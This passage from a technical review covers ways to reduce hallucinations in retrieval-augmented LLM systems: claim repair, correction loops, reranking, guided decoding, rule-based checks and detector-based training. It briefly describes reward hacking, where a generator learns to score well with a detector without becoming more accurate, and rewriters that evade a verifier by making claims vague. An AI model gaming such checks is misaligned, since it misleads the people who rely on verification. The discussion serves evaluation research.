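All three judges rank deletion first and rewriting last, although Llama's difference between replacement and rewriting could be due to chance. The size of the improvement varies widely between judges. Qwen's drop for deletion is nine times Gemma's, but Qwen was also the verifier, so its figures may partly reflect agreement with itself. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.07 and 0.48 for every pair of judges.

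None of the judges agrees closely with the human labels either. Annotators found no hallucination in 176 of the 916 answers. Of those 176, Qwen passed 25.6%, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%. A judge that flags nearly every answer can hardly detect an improvement. The ranking is probably right, but the sizes of the drops are too uncertain to use in planning a system.

The ranking is also weak evidence of which repair is best for a reader. Deletion leaves fewer sentences for a judge to object to, and a pipeline that deleted everything would score perfectly. Mulakkayala and colleagues note this, and they did not measure whether the repaired answers were still useful. The amount of text kept is a poor measure of usefulness. In one answer, the replacement step swapped a claim about a restaurant's ambience for a source sentence about its overwhelming menu, and the text counted as kept. Huang recommends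 reporting how many claims gained support and how much of the answer's supported content remained.

The repairs also changed a lot of text that RAGTruth's annotators had not marked as wrong. The verifier flagged 2,584 of the 6,921 claims that the researchers could match to the annotated text, but annotators had marked only 1,035 of those flagged claims, giving a precision of 0.401 at a recall of 0.858. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raised precision to just 0.464 and reduced recall to 0.789. Some of the apparent false alarms are probably real errors, since RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors.

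As a result, the pipeline edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that annotators had found clean. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each of the answers it edited. The edit rate is high partly because the answers average nearly nine claims each, and one false alarm is enough to change an answer. The Leiden verifier wrongly flagged about 27% of sound claims. Even at 5%, a verifier would edit 37% of clean answers with nine claims if its mistakes were independent.

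The same threshold also sent different shares of claims to repair in each task, 49.6% in answers to questions and 34.3% in summaries. A separate threshold for each task might help, though the researchers did not test this.

The choice of the 916 answers depended partly on luck in training. The detector was a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, which the researchers trained five times, changing only the random seed. Four runs had answer-level F1 scores of 77.5, 78.6, 79.3 and 79.6, and the fifth failed at inference and scored 41.4. The repair experiment used the best run. One of the five 7B runs also failed, and the other four averaged 74.8. The 13B model's lead of 3.9 points has a 95% confidence interval from −5.5 to 13.4, so training each size only once could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about which is better.

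### When the verifier refutes a sound claim

We can't tell from the Leiden data whether the edits to clean answers did any damage, but we can check for such damage in the cardiology study because the researchers audited all 606 claims that the verifier refuted on its first pass. The pipeline answered 160 questions about four European guidelines, 100 of them based on patients in published case reports. GPT-5.4 wrote and corrected the answers, and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini split them into claims and verified the claims. Three runs with each of four search settings produced 1,920 final answers.

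Of the 606 claims the verifier refuted, 284 (47%) were real hallucinations. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines and the verifier had misjudged them, 50 were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. A cardiology team that counted every refuted claim as a hallucination would have reported about twice as many hallucinations as there were.

Many of these claims recur across runs and search settings. Grouping the repeats leaves 59 distinct hallucinations and 75 distinct sound claims that the verifier misjudged.

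| Outcome after correction | Hallucinations | Sound claims refuted by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the final answer | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened to a more defensible statement | 8 | 17 |
| Turned into a new error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the refutation | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted when the rounds ran out | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

Correction fixed 64% of the hallucinations outright, but it also introduced errors into 20% of the correct claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted. The rewriter made these errors largely by following its prompt, which lists each refuted claim with the verifier's reason and an instruction to fix that problem. If a claim was already correct, the easiest way to follow that instruction is to make the claim wrong.

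When the loops ended, the verifier still refuted 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were errors: 26 hallucinations that correction never resolved, 17 errors that correction introduced, 3 claims from other guideline versions and 3 other new errors. The 49 errors affected 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%.

That impressive figure counts only errors in claims that the verifier still refuted. To estimate how many errors the verifier had missed, an internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing its verdicts and found 5 wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims are wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Across the 14,274 accepted claims, that is about 452 errors, which is more than the 284 the verifier caught and roughly one for every four answers. Even at the low end of the interval,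 there would be one for every twenty answers. The errors in the sample were small, such as a threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170, but the true share of answers with an error is probably well above 1.7%.

Having a second model check each refutation before repair would prevent some of the damage. The researchers had GPT-5.4 recheck the 606 refutations using the same passages. It agreed with 234 of the 284 correct refutations and 113 of the 235 mistaken ones. Repairing only the claims that both models refuted would have raised the share of real hallucinations among the repaired claims from 47% to 61%, but it would have left 50 of the 284 hallucinations unrepaired.

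### Why a converged loop can still be wrong

A correction loop converges when the verifier refutes nothing in the latest version of the answer. Between 85% and 95% of the cardiology loops converged, depending on the search setting. Convergence doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. The rewriter may have fixed the error, but it may instead have made the claim too vague for the verifier to refute, or reworded it so that the verifier no longer detects the error.

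Checking repeatedly can make this worse if the verifier's verdicts vary. Suppose it catches a certain error 60% of the time and the rewriter never manages to fix it. The error has a 40% chance of passing each check, and one pass ends the loop if nothing else is wrong. Over three checks, it has a 78% chance of getting through. Verdicts did vary in the cardiology study, where only about 12% of the hallucinations caught under each search setting came up in all three runs. However, each run began with a newly written answer, so in some cases the generator may not have repeated the error.

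The stopping rule lets an error through if the verifier misses it once. But if the verifier keeps refuting a correct claim, the loop can't converge until the rewriter changes that claim.

### How much error remains in the end

The Leiden results describe only the answers that the detector flagged. To estimate the effect on everything the system delivers, the misses and the false alarms have to go into the same calculation. As before, p is the share of answers that contain a hallucination, r is recall and f is the false alarm rate. Let k be the fix rate, the share of flagged bad answers that the repair makes sound, and h the harm rate, the share of wrongly flagged answers that it spoils. Then

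remaining rate = p·(1 − r·k) + (1 − p)·f·h.

In the Leiden study, the hallucination rate p is 0.349, and the detector has a recall r of 0.785 and a false-positive rate f of 0.10. The fix rate of 0.6 and harm rate of 0.05 used here are guesses, because the study's judges disagreed too much to supply them. Out of 100 answers, 34.9 contain a hallucination. The detector flags 27.4 of those and the repair fixes 16.4, which leaves 18.5. The detector also flags 6.5 of the 65.1 sound answers, and the repair introduces a hallucination into 0.3 of them. The hallucination rate therefore falls from 34.9% to 18.8%.

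Polat and colleagues derive the same formula for individual claims and compare it with their results. For molecular formulas, 22% of the models' statements were initially wrong. The system caught 82% of these errors, and regeneration with the database value fixed 97% of those caught. Without the harm term, the formula gives a final error rate of 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. Because the inputs come from the same experiment as the result, this agreement checks the arithmetic more than it tests the formula's ability to predict.

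They conclude that detection is the bottleneck. In their experiment the fix rate was always high, while recall ranged from 19% to 94% depending on the kind of fact. But their repair step receives the exact value from a database. Repairing prose from retrieved passages is harder, so improving the repair may then help more than improving the detector. The table shows the Leiden example with one or two values changed at a time.

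| Situation | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Leiden detector, fix rate 0.6, harm rate 0.05 (both assumed) | 34.9% | 18.8% |
| Same detector, perfect repair without harm | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Perfect detector, fix rate 0.6 | 34.9% | 14.0% |
| First row, but the generator hallucinates in 2% of answers | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| The same 2% generator, with a harm rate of 0.20 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The 7.5% in the second row is the 203 bad answers that the detector missed, which no repair method can reach.

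In the last row, repair makes the system worse. When only 2% of answers are bad, most flagged answers are sound, and repair does more harm than good once it spoils about 10% of them. The cardiology pipeline turned 20% of its misjudged sound claims into errors. That figure is for claims, not whole answers, but it suggests that a harm rate of 0.05 may be optimistic for rewriting. When the generator is already accurate, measuring the harm rate is at least as important as measuring the fix rate.

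Deletion seldom adds a false statement, so its harm rate in this formula is close to zero. But it also removes correct content, which the formula ignores. A builder who chooses deletion because of its low remaining hallucination rate should also count the correct claims it removed.

### How many rounds to run

If the fix rate stayed at 0.6, a second round would reduce the 18.8% in the example to about 12%, and a third to about 9%. The benefit in experiments is usually much smaller.

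*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers staff questions at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. The system scores each draft on the relevance of the retrieved evidence, how well the draft keeps to that evidence, and completeness. If the score is below 0.4, it broadens the search and writes a new draft. On a set of 50 questions, most of the gain came in the first corrective round and further rounds did not consistently help, so the deployed system stops after two.

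Even the first round's benefit is uncertain. The loop reduced the share of unsupported claims from 9.4% to 7.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On 19 questions chosen to favour harder ones, Sainju and colleagues found slightly fewer unsupported claims with the loop switched off (7.1%) than with the full system (7.7%).

On reasoning problems, the first correction also accounted for most of the improvement across six benchmarks in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026). Later rounds added nothing when the system accepted a new attempt only if its score rose. When it accepted every attempt, Qwen3-4B kept improving, while Qwen3-8B peaked in the second round. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) followed models through five rounds and found accuracy mostly flat after the first. A model might fix one mistake in the first round and make a different one in the third.

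The fix rate probably drops after the first round because the errors that remain are the ones the rewriter has already failed on. New mistakes also set a limit. Suppose each round fixes a share a of the wrong answers and breaks a share b of the right ones. Accuracy then approaches a/(a + b), and its distance from that ceiling shrinks by a factor of 1 − a − b each round. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a curve of this form:

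accuracy after t rounds = U − αᵗ·(U − initial accuracy),

where U is the ceiling and α is the factor by which the gap shrinks. Zhao and colleagues prove a comparable result for their own method, which repairs only the riskiest claims in each round. Under their assumptions, the total risk falls geometrically towards a floor, and the floor rises with the side effects of each repair and with the facts lost when the model lists them.

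Samanta and colleagues measured how self-checking changes over repeated rounds, using eight models and six reasoning benchmarks. Recall rose with each round, but specificity, the share of right answers that the model leaves alone, fell sharply. The loop itself explains some of this, because right answers that the model accepts leave early, and those that remain are largely ones it has already misjudged. Specificity can therefore fall without the model getting worse at checking, but a growing share of the right answers still in the loop are at risk of being changed to wrong ones.

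Overall, the loop fixed 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and broke 3.9% of the initially right ones. At these rates, a loop improves accuracy only if more than about 27% of the initial answers are wrong.

Asking for another review can also produce unfounded objections. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A second round, in which the reviewer could read the author's replies to its questions, raised the average number of errors found per item from 2.64 to 3.03, but it also raised false alarms from 5.23 to 8.47 and lowered precision from 0.30 to 0.20. Song did not test repair, but in a repair loop each extra false alarm would be an instruction to change something that was right.

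One round of repair is a sensible default. A second is worth testing on labelled answers, particularly if it brings in new evidence. The system should keep the earlier version unless the new one scores better.

### A rewriting service in production

*Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Microsoft built into some of its products. Its detector combines three small models: one finds names and other entities that are missing from the source, one tests entailment, and one marks unsupported words. A set of decision trees turns their outputs into a single score. GPT-4 then rewrites the flagged text. GPT-4 has long been superseded, but such systems still have to trade thoroughness against speed.

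The team tried two prompts. The first had GPT-4 reason at length about every possible error and rewrite the whole text. It removed 66.0% of the hallucinations and used 587 tokens on average, more than twice the length of the original. The second kept the reasoning short and rewrote only the faulty sentences. It removed 44.7% and used 130 tokens. Both success rates rely on GPT-4's own assessment of which hallucinations it had removed.

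A person checked a smaller sample of 630 bullet points from summaries. The detector had flagged 25 of them, and 15 of those contained a hallucination. The rewriter had fixed 10 of the 15. The team did not report what rewriting did to the 10 sound bullet points that the detector had flagged by mistake.

Before it had a rewriter, the service withheld every flagged output, or 3.2% of the total. With rewriting, it withheld only 0.58%, so about 82% of the flagged outputs became deliverable. In the human check, people judged only two thirds of the rewrites to be fixed, so some of the delivered ones may still have been wrong, although 15 cases are too few to be sure. Withholding outputs that still fail is a useful last step in any repair pipeline where no answer is better than a wrong one.

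Because so few outputs needed rewriting, the typical delay stayed at about one second, but the 98th-percentile delay rose from 2.4 to 7.1 seconds. Wang and colleagues set the detector to favour precision partly to limit rewrites, which keeps the service faster but lets more hallucinations through.

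## Reranking and independent verification as alternatives to repair

Repair can turn a correct claim into a false one. Reranking avoids that risk because it picks the highest-scoring of several answers and never edits the text. Guided decoding applies a similar idea during generation, using the detector to score possible next words and steer the generator away from unsupported ones. Independent verification of a finished answer can work without a learned score, for example by looking up each number in a database.

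### Picking one answer from several

Reranking works if at least one candidate is sound and the detector picks it. Extra samples help a lot with the first requirement. If each sample is sound with probability q, the chance that at least one of N samples is sound, called coverage, is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. Picking the right sample is harder. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that majority voting and selection by a reward model (a model trained to score answers) stopped improving at around 100 samples, while coverage kept rising. Iyengar (2026) gives an extreme case from the same data in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* On a set of mathematics problems, the samples from Llama 3 8B eventually included a correct answer 98% of the time, but majority voting stayed near 43%.

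A hallucination detector can choose among candidate solutions better than a vote can. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* tested this on problems from the mathematics benchmark Math-500 that GPT-4o-mini had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten new solutions to each problem, and the detector estimated the probability that each token was part of an error. The researchers tried three ways of combining those estimates into one score per solution.

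| How the system chose among ten solutions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on the final answer | 25.8% |
| Lowest average error probability over all tokens | 31.8% |
| Lowest average over the worst 10% of tokens | 34.3% |
| Lowest error probability of any single token | 35.2% |
| Ceiling: at least one of the ten is correct | 56.4% |

Majority voting does badly here partly because the test contains only questions that the model had already answered wrongly, so the most common answer is often wrong too. Strangely, the best rule uses only the token that the detector rates safest and ignores all the suspicious ones. It may partly reward length, since a long solution has more chances to contain one very safe token. The percentages fit a test of 236 wrong answers, in which case the two best rules would be only two answers apart. The rule that uses the worst 10% of tokens is therefore probably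 the more sensible choice.

The same study also tested repair. When GPT-4o-mini was told only that its answer was wrong, it found the right one within three rounds in 16.9% of cases. Marking the spans the detector flagged raised this to 19.9%, and marking the true errors raised it to 20.3%. Reranking therefore corrected many more answers than repair did, though it had ten attempts instead of at most three. The repair figures are also generous, because a case counted as a success if any round gave the right answer, and a deployed system would have no way to tell when to stop.

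Repair does better than reranking when the generator lacks the necessary fact. Polat and colleagues compared the two on chemistry questions. For formation energies, keeping the best of eight answers left 21% of the stated values wrong, while repair from a database left 24%. These values were in the models' training data, but the models reproduced them unreliably, so the right one often appeared among the eight. Repair did better for molecular formulas. If a model has never learned the formula of a rare compound, its samples are various wrong formulas, and reranking has no correct one to select. Reranking needed eight times as many generation calls as a single answer, and repair needed about 1.75 times as many.

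### The floor on accepted answers

Consider a detector that only accepts or rejects, and a system that delivers a random accepted answer. As before, p is the share of bad samples, r is recall and f is the false alarm rate. Then

share of accepted answers that are bad = p·(1 − r) / (p·(1 − r) + (1 − p)·(1 − f)).

The detector that Mulakkayala and colleagues ran on RAGTruth had a recall of 0.785 and a false alarm rate of 0.10. If 35 of 100 samples are bad, a detector with these error rates accepts 7.5 of the bad samples and 58.5 of the 65 sound ones, so 11.4% of the 66 accepted samples are bad.

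The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula. Drawing more makes it likelier that the detector accepts something, but an accepted answer is no more trustworthy for having had more competitors. Iyengar derives the chance of delivering a sound answer from N samples:

success = A·(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ),

where s is the chance that the detector accepts a sample (0.66 here) and A is the share of accepted samples that are sound (0.886). Success is 58.5% with one sample, 85.1% with three and 88.2% with five, and it never exceeds 88.6%.

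With one sample, the system does worse than the generator alone, which is right 65% of the time, because the detector rejects some correct answers and the system has no others to use instead. Iyengar found the same effect in real data from an agent that fixes software bugs. With one attempt per bug, filtering the fixes through a language-model verifier lowered the share of bugs resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy in that data was to use no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

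The formula also suggests that the system can save computation by stopping once the detector accepts a sample. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted answer succeeded about as often as drawing the full number of samples and used 5% to 25% less computation.

### Why hard questions raise the floor

The 11.4% is calculated as if every question were equally hard, but errors usually cluster on particular questions. Llama 3 8B solves an average problem in Iyengar's mathematics set 27% of the time, which would give 96% coverage after ten tries if all the problems were equally hard. Measured coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

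Accepted answers are worse when failures cluster on hard questions. Suppose that 35% of samples are still bad overall, but the generator fails 20% of the time on most questions and 95% of the time on a hard minority.

| Questions | Share of all questions | Bad samples | Bad among accepted samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 80% | 20% | 5.6% |
| Hard | 20% | 95% | 81.9% |

With one sample per question, the detector rejects most answers to the hard questions, and 11.4% of the accepted answers are bad, as before. With ten samples, it accepts at least one answer to 94% of the hard questions, and most of those answers are wrong, so the share of bad answers among those delivered rises to about 20%. The repair example with this detector left 18.8% of answers bad, assuming a fix rate of 0.6. Reranking looks clearly better than that repair step if errors are spread evenly, but no better if they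 cluster on hard questions, as they do here.

Human checks of real answers show the same pattern. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, studied mathematics answers that had passed an automatic verifier and grouped them by how many attempts the model had needed. Experts judged 28% of the answers wrong where two attempts were enough, 35% where the model needed three or four, and 49% where it needed five to eight. Two language models that judged the answers found the same trend but much lower rates, at most 24.4% in the last group, so a builder who used another model to check the verifier would have badly underestimated how many wrong answers it passed.

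*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already explained the pattern for code. The generator solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to contain a hidden bug.

Asking more judges doesn't always help, because a plausible wrong answer tends to fool most of them. In Iyengar's data from Math-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote over nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Because wrong acceptances grew by a larger factor (1.05) than right ones (1.03), the precision of accepted answers fell. Success barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting over nine calls cut wrong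 acceptances by a quarter and raised success by up to 4.8 points.

Adding a second generator has limited benefit, for a similar reason. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B tend to fail on the same mathematics problems, so mixing them gained only 1.6 points. The gain would have been about 5 points if their failures had been independent.

### When a graded score does better

A detector that outputs a score lets the system pick the best-scoring accepted answer instead of a random one. The floor then depends on the share of bad answers near the top of the ranking, rather than among all accepted answers. Suppose 21 of the 66 accepted samples in the example have very low risk scores, and only one of those 21 is bad. With enough samples, at least one candidate will nearly always score that low, and the floor drops from 11.4% to about 5%.

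Drawing more samples can also make the final answer worse. If the highest-scoring answers are confident, well-written errors, a larger sample is more likely to include one. Iyengar tested Weaver, a score that combines many weak judges and reward models. On Math-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, while selection by judges reached about 81%. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for the answer chosen after a single judge call.

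Published AUROCs are a poor guide to how well a detector will rerank answers. A reranker compares answers to the same question, but an AUROC usually pools answers to many questions, so a detector can raise its AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones. The verifier for software fixes had an AUROC of 0.79 over all attempts and 0.75 among attempts at the same bug. The winning answer's score also overestimates its quality, because selecting the highest score favours answers that the detector overrates.

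### Steering the text as it is written

Guided decoding needs a detector that can judge an unfinished sentence. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) define an unfinished text as supported if the source would support at least one sensible completion. For an article about a goalkeeper called Nicky, "Former goalkeeper" counts as supported, but "Former goalkeeper Jeremy" does not. They trained a detector for this task from Llama 3.2 1B, using summaries cut off at different points.

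The generator keeps three partial summaries going at once. At each step, it proposes up to 20 likely next tokens for each one, and the detector estimates the probability e that the text would still be supported with that token added. If e is below 0.5, the software adds

5·ln(e / (1 − e))

to the token's logit, the raw score from which the generator computes its probability. The added term is negative, so the token becomes less likely. At e = 0.4, its weight relative to the other tokens falls to 13% of what it was, and at e = 0.1 to about one part in 59,000. Tokens with e above 0.5 keep their original scores. Harary and colleagues first tried boosting well-supported tokens too, but the summaries got visibly worse.

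The evaluation used two sets of news articles, XSum and CNN/DM. MiniCheck, an entailment checker, measured the percentage of summary sentences that the article supports, and GPT-4.1 rated each summary from 1 to 5. Each cell shows the result without guidance, then with it.

| Generator | XSum, MiniCheck | XSum, GPT-4.1 | CNN/DM, MiniCheck | CNN/DM, GPT-4.1 | Seconds per XSum summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
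| Llama 1B | 66.7 → 74.8 | 2.53 → 3.13 | 71.7 → 79.2 | 3.23 → 3.41 | 1.7 → 4.8 |
| Llama 3B | 76.2 → 82.4 | 3.34 → 3.59 | 80.1 → 85.8 | 3.68 → 3.73 | 3.1 → 5.4 |
| Llama 8B | 81.5 → 87.0 | 3.63 → 3.84 | 87.9 → 90.8 | 3.87 → 3.90 | 5.3 → 7.2 |

The gains shrink as the generator grows. On XSum, the guided 3B model roughly equals the unguided 8B model, at a similar speed and with half the memory. On CNN/DM, it scores lower than the 8B model on both measures. The CNN/DM gains for the two larger generators are small enough in GPT-4.1's ratings that they could be due to chance.

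The MiniCheck figures are not a fully independent test. MiniCheck is a separate, larger model than the detector that steered the text, but both models do the same job. Harary and colleagues also used MiniCheck for tuning: they chose the 0.5 threshold because it gave the best MiniCheck score on development examples without reducing the overlap with reference summaries. If they had tuned on MiniCheck alone, they would have used no threshold and adjusted every token, which raised the MiniCheck score on CNN/DM from 80.7 to 87.9 but reduced the overlap.

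GPT-4.1 was not used in the tuning, but it isn't fully held out, because its predecessor GPT-4 marked errors for the detector's training data and wrote some of the examples. No person rated the summaries. Guidance scores better on both measures in every row, so the improvement is probably real, but the smaller gains measured with GPT-4.1 are the safer estimate of its size.

The detector is far from accurate, with an F1 of 0.476 on unfinished RAGTruth summaries, compared with 0.333 for a small version of MiniCheck. This accuracy seems to be enough, perhaps because the detector only has to influence the choice between a few candidate words. An older method avoids judging unfinished summaries by completing the summary for every candidate word and scoring the result. With the 1B generator on XSum, it took 114 seconds per summary and raised the MiniCheck score by only 4.2 points, about half as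 much as the new method.

Guided decoding requires access to the generator's logits, which many commercial services don't provide. It also recovers poorly from early mistakes. Once the wrong name, "Jeremy", is in the text, every continuation counts as unsupported, so the penalties no longer help the decoder choose a better word. Unless one of the other partial summaries has the right name, the result may be what Huang describes as a fluent sentence about the wrong person.

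### Questioning each claim separately

The methods so far depend on a learned score, so they inherit the detector's errors. Chain-of-Verification (2023) instead has the generator check its own draft. The generator drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft's claims, answers each question without seeing the draft, and revises the draft where the new answers disagree with it. In the museum example, one question would be "When did the museum first open?"

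This helps only if the model knows the right year. Huang points out that the draft and the checking answers come from the same memory, so a false belief will usually appear in both. When Polat and colleagues later tried Chain-of-Verification on chemical facts, it did not improve accuracy on any kind of fact they tested. The separate questions are still useful for organising a check if something other than the generator's memory answers them.

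### Checking by rule

Where the source is structured data, ordinary software can do the checking. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, built such a system for credit card recommendations. A conventional optimisation program picks one to three cards for a customer and outputs its reasons as a set of evidence records. A language model then explains the choice. For each claim it must also declare the claim's type and list the records, names and numbers that the claim uses. The software applies four checks, or gates:

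1. Every cited record exists.
2. Every declared name is on the list of names in the program's output.
3. Every declared number matches a number in the output, character for character.
4. The claim cites the right type of record. A claim that a card's fee is worth paying, for instance, must cite the record that calculates the break-even point.

If a claim fails, the model receives the error and has one attempt to correct the claim. The user receives only the claims that pass. The next table lists the number of claims that still failed each gate after that attempt, in 150 explanations per model.

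| | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1: record doesn't exist | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate 2: name not on the list | 43 | 3 | 0 |
| Gate 3: number not in the output | 97 | 84 | 1 |
| Gate 4: wrong type of record | 652 | 753 | 841 |
| Verified claims per explanation | 1.74 | 3.58 | 6.67 |

Invented records were rare even before the correction, with at most six per model. Number errors were common in the weaker models (388 for GPT-4o-mini and 182 for Llama), but Claude Sonnet made none. These counts include correct numbers in the wrong format.

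Most of the gate 4 failures are not hallucinations. The original prompt never told the models which type of record each type of claim required. Gupta examined 139 of these failures in detail, and in 138 of them the claim cited a record, but not one of the required type. Before correction, the gates rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet's. Gupta calls these rejection rates, not hallucination rates. The correction round raised the share of Sonnet's claims that passed from 52.1% to 54.3%, but the number of verified claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67 because the model made fewer claims.

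Rules like these are repeatable and fast, taking about nine millionths of a second to check a typical explanation with 14 claims. But they also wrongly reject some claims. When three people checked 25 claims by hand, all three accepted four that the software had rejected. The software had rejected them mainly because the model gave a number such as 2400.0 where the list had 2400.00.

The gaps in coverage are more serious. The software checks only what the model declares, so a claim with empty lists can pass whatever its text contains. One of the 25 claims passed this way, and all three people rejected it. The third gate also checks only that a number occurs somewhere in the output. A claim that gives one card's fee as another's can therefore pass, because both the name and the number are on the lists.

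Ordinary prose is even harder to check. A rule for numbers could catch the invented happy-hour times of 4 to 7 pm in a RAGTruth answer, but not the change from "onions" to "cooked onions" in a recipe, because "cooked" is neither a name nor a number.

A rule's accuracy also depends on its reference data and its parser. Polat and colleagues compared models' statements about band gaps, an electronic property of materials, with a database of computed values. The check flagged 116 statements as errors, but 107 of them gave correct experimental measurements, which differ systematically from the computed values. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote molecular formulas with subscript characters that the software couldn't parse. Half of its formulas were wrong, and the checker caught almost none of the errors.

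### When no candidate is sound

The approaches differ most on questions that the generator can't answer.

| Approach | What it changes in the answer | Main cost | If the generator has no sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Deletes or rewrites flagged claims | A check of each claim, plus rewriting | Can still succeed if a source supplies the fact |
| Reranking | Nothing | Several complete answers and a score for each | Delivers the bad answer with the best score, or none |
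| Guided decoding | The choice of words during writing | Detector calls at every token | Picks the least suspicious wording, which may be vague or still wrong |
| Independent verification | Nothing, unless the system removes failed claims | Questions, look-ups or rules for each claim | Rejects what it can check, and may leave little to deliver |

A reranking system can deliver nothing when the detector rejects every candidate, but this safeguard can weaken as the number of samples grows. On the hard questions in the worked example, 95% of samples are bad, so ten samples contain no sound answer 60% of the time. If the detector catches each bad answer with probability 0.785, independently of the others, it rejects all ten in only 9% of these cases, and the user receives a bad answer in the other 91%. With three bad samples, it would reject all of them 48% of the time. If the generator repeats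 the same mistake and the detector gives the same verdict every time, the rejection rate stays closer to 78.5% however many samples there are.

A reranker that can abstain should draw fewer samples than one that must always answer. How many fewer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* adds a penalty for each false positive and finds that, if the penalty is high enough, the best number of samples is zero, meaning that the system shouldn't attempt the task.

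Withholding output also has drawbacks. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) tested models on trivia questions with a rule that withholds the answer when a model's sampled answers disagree. The rule reduced hallucinated answers, but it also withheld answers unnecessarily, especially with smaller models. In Gupta's system, 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no verified claim left to show the user, compared with 1.3% of Claude Sonnet's. Gupta suggests showing a fixed template instead, filled in from the program's output, which is possible only because the program has already computed the right answer.

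## Training the generator on the detector's scores

Repair and reranking run a detector every time the system answers. A developer can instead use the detector before release to train the generator to make fewer of the errors the detector flags. This risks reward hacking, in which the generator learns to write answers that score well without being more accurate.

### Two ways to train on a score

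To make pairs for preference training, the detector either picks the better of two answers or guides another model in correcting a bad one. DPO then minimises this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β·log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β·log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)] )

Here y₊ is the chosen answer and y₋ is the rejected one. π is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a higher β keeps the model in training closer to the starting model. The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely than it was at the start and the rejected one less likely.

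The formula doesn't include the reason the chosen answer is better. If the chosen answers are more accurate but also shorter, the model learns to write shorter answers as well as more accurate ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, expected this because leaving things out often makes an answer more accurate, so they paired only answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%.

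For reinforcement learning, most of the studies below use GRPO, a method that samples a group of new answers to one prompt, often eight, and compares their rewards, which here come from the detector:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes every token of an above-average answer more likely and every token of a below-average answer less likely. The detector evaluates the generator's current mistakes rather than those of an earlier version.

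The detector has to be fast. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses VeriScore, which extracts each factual claim from an answer, searches the web and checks the claim against the results. The original VeriScore software took about two minutes per answer. A parallel version took less than five seconds but needed 32 GPUs for the checking alone.

### Learning from corrected answers

In *RAG-HAT*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs for NewsBreak, a local news service. The models are long superseded, but the experiment is still useful because the team scored the trained generator with their own detector, with GPT-4 Turbo and with human annotators.

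1. The team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on RAGTruth's labels to say whether each sentence contains a hallucination. A second round of training taught it to describe the error. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the descriptions for this second round, and tried again whenever its verdict disagreed with the human label.
2. The generator, Qwen1.5-4B-Chat, answered prompts from RAGTruth, news articles to summarize and questions from web users.
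3. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote each flagged answer, using the detector's description of the error. It also toned down doubtful claims in answers that had passed. One answer, for example, called a restaurant's honey avocado ale popular with customers because a single reviewer had recommended it.
4. The detector checked the rewritten answers, and GPT-4 Turbo repeated the rewriting if it found a hallucination.
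5. The rewritten answer became the chosen one in each pair, and the original became the rejected one.

Models trained on these pairs alone wrote shorter answers. To counter this, the team deleted a random sentence from some of the chosen answers and used the shortened copies as additional rejected answers. These penalty pairs make up 4,551 of the 19,721 pairs in the final set. About 61% of all pairs start from answers by the GPT and Llama models in RAGTruth rather than by Qwen, so much of the training was on mistakes that Qwen might not have made.

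The next table gives the share of answers with a hallucination on 450 RAGTruth test prompts.

| Evaluator | Before training | After training | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-HAT's detector | 36.9% | 22.7% | 14.2 | 38.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 51.3% | 41.3% | 10.0 | 19.5% |
| Human annotators | 34.4% | 25.7% | 8.7 | 25.3% |

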